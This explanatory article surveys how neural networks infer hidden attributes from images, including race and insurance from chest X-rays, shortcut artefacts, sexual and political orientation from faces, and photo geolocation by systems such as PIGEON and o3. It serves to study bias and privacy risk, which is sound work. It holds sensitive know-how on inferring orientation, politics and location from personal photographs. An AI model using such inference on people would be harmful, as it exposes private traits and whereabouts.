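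Networks tested on new patients from the collection they were trained on reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. The researchers then tested each network on the other two collections, where AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across the three racial groups. A network that had learned only some practice particular to the Boston hospital would have failed on images from Atlanta. On outside data, the AUCs for chest CT scans were 0.87 and 0.90. On new patients from Emory, the AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and about 0.91 for neck X-rays.

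#### Testing known differences between groups

Racial groups in the United States differ on average in weight, disease and breast density, and any of these might be visible in the image. In statistics, a third factor that is tied to both the image and the attribute in this way is a confounder. The researchers checked how well each one predicts race without the image:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
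|---|---|
| Body-mass index (CheXpert) | 0.55 |
| Disease labels (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.61 |
| Disease labels (CheXpert) | 0.57 |
| Breast density (Emory) | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age (Emory) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory) | 0.65 |
| The mammogram itself (Emory) | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray itself (all three collections) | 0.94–0.99 |

They also held some confounders constant. Among patients of similar body-mass index, the networks still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. On X-rays that showed no disease, the AUC was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients.

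These tests rule out the recorded confounders as the main explanation, but the records are crude. Body-mass index reduces a person's build to one number, while an X-ray shows shoulder width and the distribution of fat and muscle. A list of diagnoses omits anything too mild for a radiologist to report. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many such features together could account for part of the result.

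Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also removed the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. This makes bone density an unlikely explanation, although some bone tissue may have remained visible.

#### Filtering, cropping and shrinking the images

A low-pass filter keeps an image's broad shapes and blurs its fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and texture. The researchers trained and tested networks on images filtered to different degrees. Performance stayed high on low-pass images until they were badly degraded, and on high-pass images even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

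If the networks had relied on one kind of cue, such as the outline of the chest or the grain of the image, one of the two filters should have removed it. The information must therefore exist in more than one form. These forms may not all be anatomical, because the way a machine exposes and processes an image can affect both its broad shading and its fine texture.

The researchers cropped the images to test whether the information about race sits in one place. X-rays often carry small markers near the edge, and a network could use any pattern in how staff place them. The researchers divided each image into a grid of nine squares. Removing any single square made little difference to the predictions, and in most cases one square alone worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from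 the full image. These results rule out a marker in one corner as the explanation, but not a cause that affects the whole image.

At 160 by 160 pixels or more, the AUC stayed above 0.95. It fell at lower resolutions but was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. An image that small cannot show ribs or blood vessels. It shows only the rough distribution of light and dark, which depends on the patient's build and position and on the machine's settings. This distribution explains only a weak signal, because the AUC was much higher at full size.

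Networks trained on images from one hospital site or one type of equipment also kept their performance. But staff can adjust a machine's exposure settings for each patient, so this result does not rule out differences in those settings.

One earlier result seems to conflict with these findings. Jabbour and colleagues tried to predict race from 1,296 chest X-rays and reached an AUC of only 0.66. They had trained their network on other collections and then adjusted only its final layers. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the score. The small number of images may also have contributed.

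### Health insurance from normal chest X-rays

A patient's insurance reflects money and employment, and has no obvious physical sign. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with public insurance. In the United States, the main public programmes are Medicaid, for people with low incomes, and Medicare, mainly for people over 65.

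The researchers excluded patients aged 65 or over, because nearly all of them have Medicare. They also kept only images with no labelled disease and no medical devices, so that a network could not use illness as a clue. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. The best of three types of network reached an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When the researchers shuffled the insurance labels, all three types dropped to about 0.5, as expected if the networks had learned a real link between the images and the labels.

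The network could be using race, age and sex to predict insurance type. In the MIMIC-CXR training data, 43.5% of images from White patients came from someone with private insurance, compared with 27.1% of those from Black patients. But a model given only race, age and sex, without any image, reached just 0.59, and a network trained on White patients alone still reached 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR, so race cannot explain most of the result. Age is harder to exclude, because the model without images received only three broad age bands, while a network might estimate age much more precisely from an X-ray.

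Chen and colleagues suggest that poverty leaves physical traces through stress, diet and limited medical care. They argue that differences between hospitals and equipment cannot fully explain the results, since the best score came from MIMIC-CXR, which covers a single hospital. That argument is weak because MIMIC-CXR also supplied nearly six times as many images, which the researchers themselves give as a likely reason for its higher score.

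Two other explanations remain possible. Frontal X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with the patient in bed. The study combined both types, and patients with different insurance may get each type at different rates. The public group also probably included people with long-term conditions that the chest labels did not cover, because people under 65 can qualify for Medicare through disability.

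As in the race study, the signal was spread across the image. Removing any one of nine squares barely changed the score, and a single square alone gave scores between 0.59 and 0.64. The scores don't identify the cause either, since the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays scored about as high.

### What this means for diagnosis

A model built to detect disease may use a patient's race or insurance without anyone noticing. Removing race from the training records does not prevent this, because the model can still infer race from the images. A radiologist who checks the model's answers cannot see race in those images.

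Inferring a patient's race could change a model's diagnosis if disease rates in its training data differ by race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) analysed part of the MIMIC-CXR dataset, in which 27% of scans from White patients but 16% of those from Black patients were labelled as showing pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Suppose a model learned to combine race with the visible signs of fluid in the statistically optimal way. If it gave a White patient a 50% chance of having fluid, it would give a Black patient with the same visible signs about a 34% chance. If the two groups really differ in how often they have the condition, this adjustment makes the model more accurate on average. But if doctors had missed more cases among Black patients, the model would repeat their errors.

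Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues argue that the ability to recognise race could be a cause. They took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal layers fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race. This layer is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. It predicted race successfully, which shows that the disease model's internal numbers carry information about race.

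Glocker and colleagues object that this does not show that the model uses race to detect disease. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer then weighs these numbers to reach a diagnosis. Two tasks can rely on the same numbers but weigh them differently. For example, if there were only two numbers, their sum might indicate disease and their difference race. A probe could then recover race perfectly, even though race has no effect on the diagnosis.

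The gaps in error rates are hard to interpret because the groups also differed in age and disease rates. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than patients in the other groups. When the researchers resampled the test data to match the groups on both factors, the gaps shrank but did not disappear. Differences between the groups of patients therefore explain part of the apparent bias, and the cause of the rest remains uncertain.

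Hospitals can make such comparisons only if they know each patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend including self-reported race in imaging datasets where possible and checking how well models perform by race, sex and age. Deleting race from the records leaves information about race in the images and makes it harder to tell whether a model misses more disease in one group than in another.

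## When is the hidden signal real, and when is it an artefact?

An unexpected signal may come from the body, as the sex difference in retinal photographs apparently does. It may instead be an artefact, a pattern created by how people collected, processed or selected the data. A network that relies on an artefact has learned a shortcut.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that a knee should not reveal. They took X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research programme on joint disease, and labels from patients' answers to diet surveys. They used more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Small standard networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers write that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", but they also rule out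 chance.

The clinic is one likely link between a knee X-ray and a patient's diet. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, trained on the same collection, that could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinic had taken an X-ray. If patients at different clinics eat and drink differently, a network that identifies the clinic can predict a patient's diet without any information from the knee.

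The effect of such a cue is easy to calculate. If a share *a* of the people with an attribute have the cue, and a share *b* of the people without it, a network that uses only this cue has an AUC of

½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

If 70% of the patients who avoid beer attended one clinic, compared with 30% of those who drink it, recognising that clinic alone would give an AUC of 0.70. Real differences between clinics are probably smaller, so the networks presumably combined several cues. Hill's team found that a network could learn the year an X-ray was taken, as well as equipment and site markers.

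Some of the cues may come from the body. Hill told Dartmouth Health that the problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender", which implies that such clues play a part. If men and women differ in how often they drink beer, a network that infers sex from an image of the knee can predict beer drinking somewhat more accurately. That inference is indirect, but it does not depend on which machine took the image.

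The researchers tried to block the shortcuts, with little success. When they prevented a network from learning one pattern, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Training adjusts a network to reduce its error, so if a clinic's marker already predicts the label, the network makes little use of a second cue that carries the same information. Covering the marker raises the error, and the network can then reduce it by learning the second cue. Clinic, equipment and year tend to go together, so each can partly replace the others. Hill and colleagues conclude that researchers need much stronger evidence before they announce that medical images contain a new attribute.

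Shortcuts also affect models for ordinary diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert drains to treat the condition, so a network that looks for them finds patients already being treated and may miss those who are not. *RoentMod*, which presents a system for editing synthetic chest X-rays, addresses the same problem. It also lists differences between intensive care and outpatient departments as a source of shortcuts, since the two treat patients with different illnesses and may produce images that look different.

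### How much of the race signal comes from the machine?

The networks that recognised race in chest X-rays also worked at other hospitals, so the signal cannot come from something specific to one hospital. It could still come from a practice that many hospitals share.

One such practice is to X-ray patients in bed from front to back instead of from back to front. Aslani and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* that the view is therefore a clue to how ill a patient is. It is also a clue to race if racial groups differ in how often they receive each view.

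Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings for taking and processing images in two widely used datasets influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because the original datasets contained biases. Lotter then corrected for differences in these settings without using patients' race. This reduced a known bias in which disease models miss more illness in some groups than in others.

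Lotter's result shows that the settings matter, but many other factors probably contribute. Under the formula for a yes-or-no cue, the view alone would produce an AUC of 0.95 only if the two racial groups differed by 90 percentage points in how often they receive it, for example 95% against 5%. No plausible difference in care is that large. Exposure and image processing vary more finely than the view, and a combination of settings could contribute more than the view alone.

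*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites an experiment in which Burns and colleagues discarded the picture, kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, and could still identify race. Both exposure settings and the amount of fat and muscle in front of the lungs change these counts, so the result fits either explanation.

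Two other studies attribute more of the signal to confounders. For *Not So Black and White* (2023), Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish White from non-White patients on X-rays from Stanford, and tested it on X-rays from Boston. They changed the mix of test patients until every White patient was a woman and every non-White patient was a man. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87, and a similar change for age brought it to 0.85. They conclude that race prediction may depend primarily on confounders. Their numbers support a weaker claim, since a network that relied mainly on sex or age would have lost much more accuracy.

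*RadDiff* (2026) presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ. Its developers trained a classifier to predict race on 15,000 images, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then compared the images it classified as White with those it classified as Asian, using only predictions made with over 95% confidence. They conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the predictions. Listing differences between images does not by itself show how much accuracy the classifier would lose without them, so "largely" goes beyond this evidence.

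The settings therefore explain part of the race signal, but probably not all of it. The rest could plausibly come from subtle differences in body build, which hospital records hardly capture.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

For face photographs, the dispute is over whether networks detect facial structure or the way people present themselves. Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. A network built to recognise people turned each face into a list of numbers, and a classifier used these to predict sexual orientation. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. People doing the same task scored 61% for men and 54% for women, according to Inverse.

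Wang and Kosinski argued that the difference lay largely in fixed facial features. They reported that gay men had more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones, and took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, object to inferring a cause from a model's accuracy. The femininity scores came from a network trained to tell men from women, which may respond to make-up as well as bone structure.

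The most detailed objection is *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov. They surveyed 8,000 Americans with 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, gay men wore glasses more often than straight men, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have a beard or moustache. Gay men were also more likely to say they liked how they looked in glasses, so that difference seems to be a matter of taste.

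These answers alone could be used to predict orientation almost as well as the network did. For a pair of women, one lesbian and one straight, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, hair length, lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70%, compared with the network's 71%. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

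The critics attribute the differences in face shape to camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one taken from above does the reverse. They suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay people photograph themselves head-on. Developers of face-recognition networks try to cancel out such effects but do not fully succeed. A classifier using the same network's output picked out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 images.

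The survey shows that presentation could produce the score for women, but not that the network used presentation. The critics give no figure to compare with the 81% for men. Their claim about camera angles rests on averaged faces and a photographer's advice, not on measurements. An earlier study they cite gives more direct evidence. In it, people identified gay men from Facebook pictures about 58% of the time, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

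Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* lists two replications by other teams with independently collected data. Replications make a fluke unlikely, but they can separate the effect of facial structure from that of presentation only if presentation is constant across the photographs.

### Political orientation and standardised photographs

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Shown one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm picked correctly in 72% of pairs, compared with about 55% for people in earlier studies. Kosinski then tested how far features with familiar names could predict the answer. These are the results for Facebook users:

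| Information used | Pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Facial hair or eyewear | 51–52% |
| Emotional expression | 57% |
| Head orientation | 58% |
| All of these features together | 59% |
| A 100-item personality questionnaire | 66% |
| The face, in pairs matched for age, gender and ethnicity | 71% |
| The face, in any pair | 73% |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look more surprised. The gap between 59% and 73% is evidence that a few obvious habits don't explain everything. But software measured pose and expression, and its measurements matched human ratings only moderately well. Kosinski accepts that measuring more of these features, and measuring them better, might explain the whole result.

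Clothing can also affect the score. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, studied about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They converted the photographs to greyscale because Danish parties use red and blue, and cropped them to the face. Heat maps showed that the network for men was still using shirt collars. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 61% after a tighter crop, equal to the accuracy for women. The networks correctly classified 61% of women and 57% of men in the national parliament.

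For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang removed most of these cues before taking the pictures. The 591 participants, recruited at an American private university, wore black T-shirts, took off jewellery and make-up, shaved, tied back their hair and faced the camera with a neutral expression. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated with political orientation at 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is equivalent to telling the liberal from the conservative in about 63% of pairs, using the same conversion that equates the 72% in Kosinski's earlier study with a correlation of 0.38.

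The drop from 72% does not show how much grooming and pose contributed, because the new algorithm also learned from only 591 people instead of about a million. A model trained on the standardised photographs still worked weakly on official portraits of 3,401 politicians, with a correlation of 0.13, equivalent to judging about 57% of pairs correctly.

The study also reports that people did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. This figure comes from averaging 11 raters' guesses per photograph, and only 145 photographs had that many ratings. One rater's guesses correlated at 0.02, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 13 raters and 59 photographs, the correlation was again 0.02. The researchers attribute that drop to the small number of photographs, but the peak of 0.21 is uncertain for the same reason.

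Conservatives in the study had slightly larger lower faces. Andrews and colleagues argue that head tilt could explain the result, since it changes the apparent size of the chin. The photographers told participants to hold their chins level and checked that both ears looked the same size. Comparing the ears detects a head turned sideways but could miss one tilted slightly up or down, so tilt remains a possible explanation. However, nobody has shown that liberals and conservatives in this sample tilted their heads differently.

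Even a stable difference between faces need not be innate. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant, that poverty or illness may shape both faces and opinions, or that years of smiling may leave wrinkles.

### Tests that separate the explanations

**External data.** *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned which hospital an image came from. Testing on images from a new hospital can expose this shortcut, but not one that also works at the new hospital. Kosinski's classifiers were still right for 68% of pairs on average when he tested them on profile pictures from a different website or country, but people choose and pose for their pictures on all of these sites.

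**Matched groups.** Researchers can compare people who are alike on a suspected confounder, as Kosinski did for age, gender and ethnicity. They can also reverse the confounder's link to the outcome between training and testing. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They selected scans so that the disease was more common in one sex during training and in the other during testing. Performance generally fell for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training. Networks that relied only on signs of disease should have been much less affected. Both methods require a record of the confounder, and if that record is crude, people in the same group may still differ on it.

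A **confounder-only baseline** predicts the attribute from suspected confounders alone, without the image. The eyeshadow rule and the body-mass index test in the X-ray study of race are examples. If the baseline scores as well as the image model, there is no need to assume that the image contains anything more. If it scores much lower, something else contributes to the image model's score, but that could be a confounder nobody measured.

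Occluding the hair or background in the standardised photographs hardly changed the predictions. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe to measure how much information about race a chest X-ray disease model held. When they hid everything except the lungs and a margin around them, the probe's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.57 on external data but barely changed on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

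Occlusion works poorly for cues that affect the whole picture, such as exposure or head tilt. Sourget and colleagues (2025) found in *Mask of Truth* that a network may also rely on the right region but use the wrong feature within it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks to study cues that people cannot see. The first is a disease model trained on balanced data, the second is the disease model under suspicion, and the third predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the suspect model gives extra weight to the regions that matter for predicting sex, it may be using sex as a shortcut.

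One test is to train a network to predict which clinic took an image, or in which year. If it succeeds, the network being studied could use that information as a shortcut, but the test does not show that it does. Researchers can then train and test that network on images from one clinic, one machine and one year. A large fall in its score would suggest an artefact, provided enough images remain to train on.

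Automated versions of these checks need testing too. Cajas and colleagues ran 12 shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of them raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. However, only five detectors responded to a weak shortcut the researchers had planted, so this rule would have missed it.

### An artefact can still expose people

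To study whether sexual orientation affects the shape of the face, a researcher has to exclude the effects of make-up and camera angle. The distinction matters less to someone with a dating profile, because strangers can see the make-up and the angle in the photograph too. Kosinski makes a similar point about political orientation, arguing that few people could keep changing their expression or head position in every picture, even if they knew which habits revealed their politics. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also accept that their objection does not remove the privacy concern.

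How much an artefact exposes people depends on where it holds. An insurer with knee X-rays from an unrelated hospital would probably learn little from Hill's network about whether the patients drink beer. Someone with X-rays from the same clinics and years, but without the diet surveys, could guess the missing answers better than chance. Artefacts can also disappear. If fashions in make-up or glasses change, a classifier that relies on them will lose accuracy, whereas one that relies on bone structure would not.

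Mistaking an artefact for a fact about bodies causes a different kind of harm. Andrews and colleagues describe a product marketed to defence contractors, whose makers claim it can detect "terrorism" and "bingo playing" from faces. A buyer who believes that faces reveal character may trust such a label over what the person says. People who do not fit the stereotype, such as a straight woman who never wears make-up, are the most likely to be mislabelled.

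A privacy test should therefore use data in the form people will share. Rasmussen and colleagues had good reason to crop out the shirt collars, because they were studying faces. But for a candidate whose online photograph shows the collar, the relevant accuracy is the 65% achieved with collars visible, not the 61% achieved with them cropped out.

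## How do models tell where a photograph was taken?

Image geolocation uses what a photograph shows to estimate where it was taken. People compete at it in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate scenes from Google Street View. Human experts can therefore do it, but few people who post a holiday photo expect anyone to try it on theirs.

Researchers report the share of a model's guesses that fall within set distances of the true location. By convention, a guess within 1 km counts as finding the right street, within 25 km the city, within 200 km the region and within 750 km the country. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so singling out a circle with a 25 km radius takes about 16 bits of information, and one with a 1 km radius takes about 25 bits. Locating a real photograph takes somewhat fewer bits, because photographs cluster where people live and travel.

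Phones often save GPS coordinates in the image file's metadata. A program that reads them can give the location without using the picture, so testers delete the metadata or take a screenshot, which copies only the visible image.

### From photo databases to map cells

In 2008, James Hays and Alexei Efros published IM2GPS, the first system to try to locate photographs taken anywhere on Earth. It reduced each photograph to a set of hand-designed visual features, searched a large database of photographs with known locations for the closest match, and guessed that match's location. The method works well for landmarks because many people photograph them. To cover ordinary places, it would need a database so large that *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) calls it infeasible.

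Google's PlaNet (2016) divided the world map into cells and trained a neural network to choose the cell where a photograph was taken. Earlier networks that output coordinates directly had performed poorly. Using cells lets a network represent uncertainty. If a street could be in Spain or Argentina, the network can assign a high probability to both places, whereas a network that outputs coordinates might average the two and place the photograph in the Atlantic.

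Large map cells limit precision, but small ones contain few training photographs. Ordinary training also penalises a guess in a neighbouring cell as heavily as one on another continent.

PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues built at Stanford, addresses these problems in several steps:

1. Its cells follow national and administrative borders, where road markings and signs often change. The program merges districts with few training photographs and splits crowded ones.
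2. In training, cells near the right one earn partial credit. A cell's weight is exp(−(*d* − *d*₀)/75), where *d* is the distance in kilometres from the true location to the centre of that cell, and *d*₀ the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets a weight of 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02.
3. The network starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with captions. The team trained it further on captions that gave the region, the climate and the side of the road on which people drive. Some also gave the month, to stop the network from treating all snow as a sign of polar latitudes.
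4. Within the five most probable cells, the program compares the photograph's embedding with those of training photographs and picks the best match. This brings back the database search of IM2GPS, but over a much smaller area.

The team trained PIGEON on 100,000 Street View locations, using four pictures of each that together covered all 360 degrees. On 5,000 other locations, 5.4% of its guesses were within 1 km, 40.4% within 25 km, 78.3% within 200 km and 94.5% within 750 km. In a simpler version of the system, using one picture instead of four raised the median error from 61 to 131 km.

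PIGEON then played 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who did not know they were facing a program. Its average error was smaller than that of players in the top 0.01%. It also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

For ordinary photographs, the team trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on more than four million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. Specialised systems have continued to improve, as *GeoMetric* (2026) shows on the 237 photographs of the original IM2GPS test:

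| System | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.4% | 24.5% | 37.6% | 53.6% |
| PIGEOTTO (2023) | 14.8% | 40.9% | 63.3% | 82.3% |
| GeoMetric (2026) | 24.9% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 83.5% |

Such scores may overstate how well a system handles unfamiliar places. Haas and colleagues found that in four standard test sets, including this one, 58% to 77% of the photographs were taken within 100 metres of a picture in their training data. *Pinpoint* (2026) raises a similar concern and adds a test on street views at least 1 km from any training image.

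### Written knowledge about places

A general vision-language model can use what people have written about places to work out where a photograph was taken. GeoGuessr players, for example, publish guides to each country's signs, bollards and other roadside fixtures. GPT-4 used written knowledge in a similar way when it applied Melbourne's traffic rules to an online comment.

For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 written explanations from three top players, including the 2025 world champion. The players usually started with a continent or a climate and narrowed it down. They cited infrastructure such as utility poles most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. One expert placed a photograph in Norway because the outer lines on the road had long dashes, whereas Sweden uses short ones. A model that has learned this rule from text can apply it by detecting the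 dashes in a photograph.

Light can also help locate a photograph, because the height of the noon sun above the horizon depends only on latitude and date. If a post in the northern hemisphere casts a noon shadow as long as the post itself at the spring equinox, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the latitude is 45 degrees north. At any other time of day the sun is lower, so the same calculation gives only an upper limit on the latitude.

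### How the ability surfaced in a chatbot

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, a photograph of a beach. The model correctly identified the beach as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Sceptics suggested that the model had read metadata, traced Piper's internet address or remembered earlier conversations.

Scott Alexander tested these explanations in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. The first picture came from Street View, and the others were old personal photographs that had never been online. He took a screenshot of each, resaved it in a drawing program and flipped it left to right, which makes it harder to match against Street View. All but one were taken more than a thousand miles from where he was, so his location was little help to the model. He also used Piper's long prompt, which told the model to list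 what it saw before interpreting it and to keep looking for alternatives.

| Picture | Where it was | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, with a specific guess about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct, to within 8 km |
| A student's room | Northern California | Ohio, offered as a typical example |
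| Blades of grass | Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong in fourth place |
| A suburban house | Michigan | Minnesota |

The precautions rule out metadata and memory of the personal photographs themselves, but the model could still have been trained on other pictures of the same places. Thousands of trekkers have photographed the mountains around Gorak Shep. Six pictures are also too few to estimate a success rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports mixed results from readers who repeated the exercise. In one reader's test of five photographs, o3 got one exactly right and put another on the wrong continent.

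Sam Patterson, a competitive GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against o3. The model was closer in only two of them but won narrowly on points, as Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the files. o3 rejected a point in suburban Bangkok because it did not fit a scene from the Andes. Web search was a more serious complication. Patterson concedes, in an account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, that a search probably helped o3 in the Austrian round, but he adds that it was still very capable in rounds without one.

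Street View pictures also contain a shortcut, because Google's cameras and vehicles differ between countries (Patterson, quoted in Willison, 2025). In Nigeria and Tunisia, for example, a second car follows the camera car. Experienced players use such signs, and models may have learned them too, but those signs would not help with a holiday photograph.

### Models against champions in 2026

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as agents that could turn the camera, zoom and move along the street. The models had no internet access and up to 40 steps per location. The test included 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships, for which the human players' guesses are on record.

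A guess that misses by *d* kilometres scores 5,000 × exp(−10*d*/14,917). A miss of 100 km therefore earns about 4,676 points, and a miss of 1,000 km about 2,557. These are the human result and a selection of the models' results on the championship rounds:

| Player | Average score | Miss that would earn this score | Average score when unable to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two finalists | 4,770 | 70 km | – |
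| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 207 km | 4,646 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 223 km | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3,964 | 346 km | 3,686 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 362 km | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 404 km | 4,100 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 3,138 | 695 km | 4,249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 854 km | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 1,611 km | 3,939 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 3,179 km | 1,939 |

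The human score is a demanding standard because it takes the better of two finalists' guesses in every round. However, the players had only a minute per round. They could click on a map, whereas the models had to state coordinates.

Many of the low scores come from missing answers. Across all 23 models, 46% of championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that it did not know. Claude Fable 5 used up its steps in 15 of the 42 rounds. Most models scored higher when they could not move, since they wasted fewer steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 came within about 125 points of the finalists. Gemini 3.5 Flash can infer much more from a single viewpoint than its main score suggests.

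The championship rounds had been broadcast, so they could have been in the models' training data. Mao and colleagues therefore added 80 locations of their own. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 of the 23 scored higher on the new set, so memorised broadcasts probably did not inflate the results.

The gap between models and experts is smaller at the country level. Talreja and colleagues' three experts named the right country 90%, 97% and 97% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%, Gemini 3 Pro 90% and GPT-5 88%. The experts occasionally used a compass, which the models didn't have. *GeoAgent* (2026) concludes that leading models do better than non-experts. It recruited six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience for 380 rounds, and their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km.

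Results on collections of single photographs vary a lot. On a benchmark called PAVED, *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports these shares of correct guesses:

| Model | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.5% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 14.9% | 54.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 39.4% | 67.5% |

But in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash placed only 21% of Flickr photographs within 25 km of their true location, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2. Gemini placed only 29% within 2,000 km. A model that can find the right city for a fifth of the photographs should find the right part of the world for many of the others, so Gemini probably often gave no usable answer.

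### Privacy International's study

The London-based campaign group Privacy International published *Nowhere to Hide?* in February 2026. The report came out of a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute and carried out with three universities. Researchers from the universities had already published the project's main tests in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025). They removed all metadata from four sets of images and asked 25 models for the country, city, neighbourhood, exact place and coordinates.

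GPT-4.1 did best. It placed 61% of pictures that resemble social media posts within 1 km of the right location, compared with 19% to 23% of Flickr photographs. On street views from around the world, only 12% of its guesses were within 100 km. About 85% of the social media pictures contained text, so shop names and signs probably account for much of the difference. The 61% figure is relevant to privacy because people's real photographs often contain text too, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can locate photographs without text.

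Privacy International's claim that models can locate "any given photo" with striking accuracy goes beyond these results. But newer models do much better on street scenes. On Mao and colleagues' 80 locations, Claude Opus 4.8's average score corresponded to a miss of 141 km. Part of that gain comes from letting the model look around, which had also helped PIGEON.

o3 had the best average accuracy for both cities and countries, but placed only 37% of the social media pictures within 1 km of their true location. Across the four sets, it gave no usable coordinates for a third of the images, partly because of refusals. Its score for precise locations therefore depends on how often it refused as well as on its ability to locate pictures.

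Privacy International lists twelve types of risk. Eight concern what people can do with the models and how the effects fall on society:

- identifying people, including those in supposedly anonymous data
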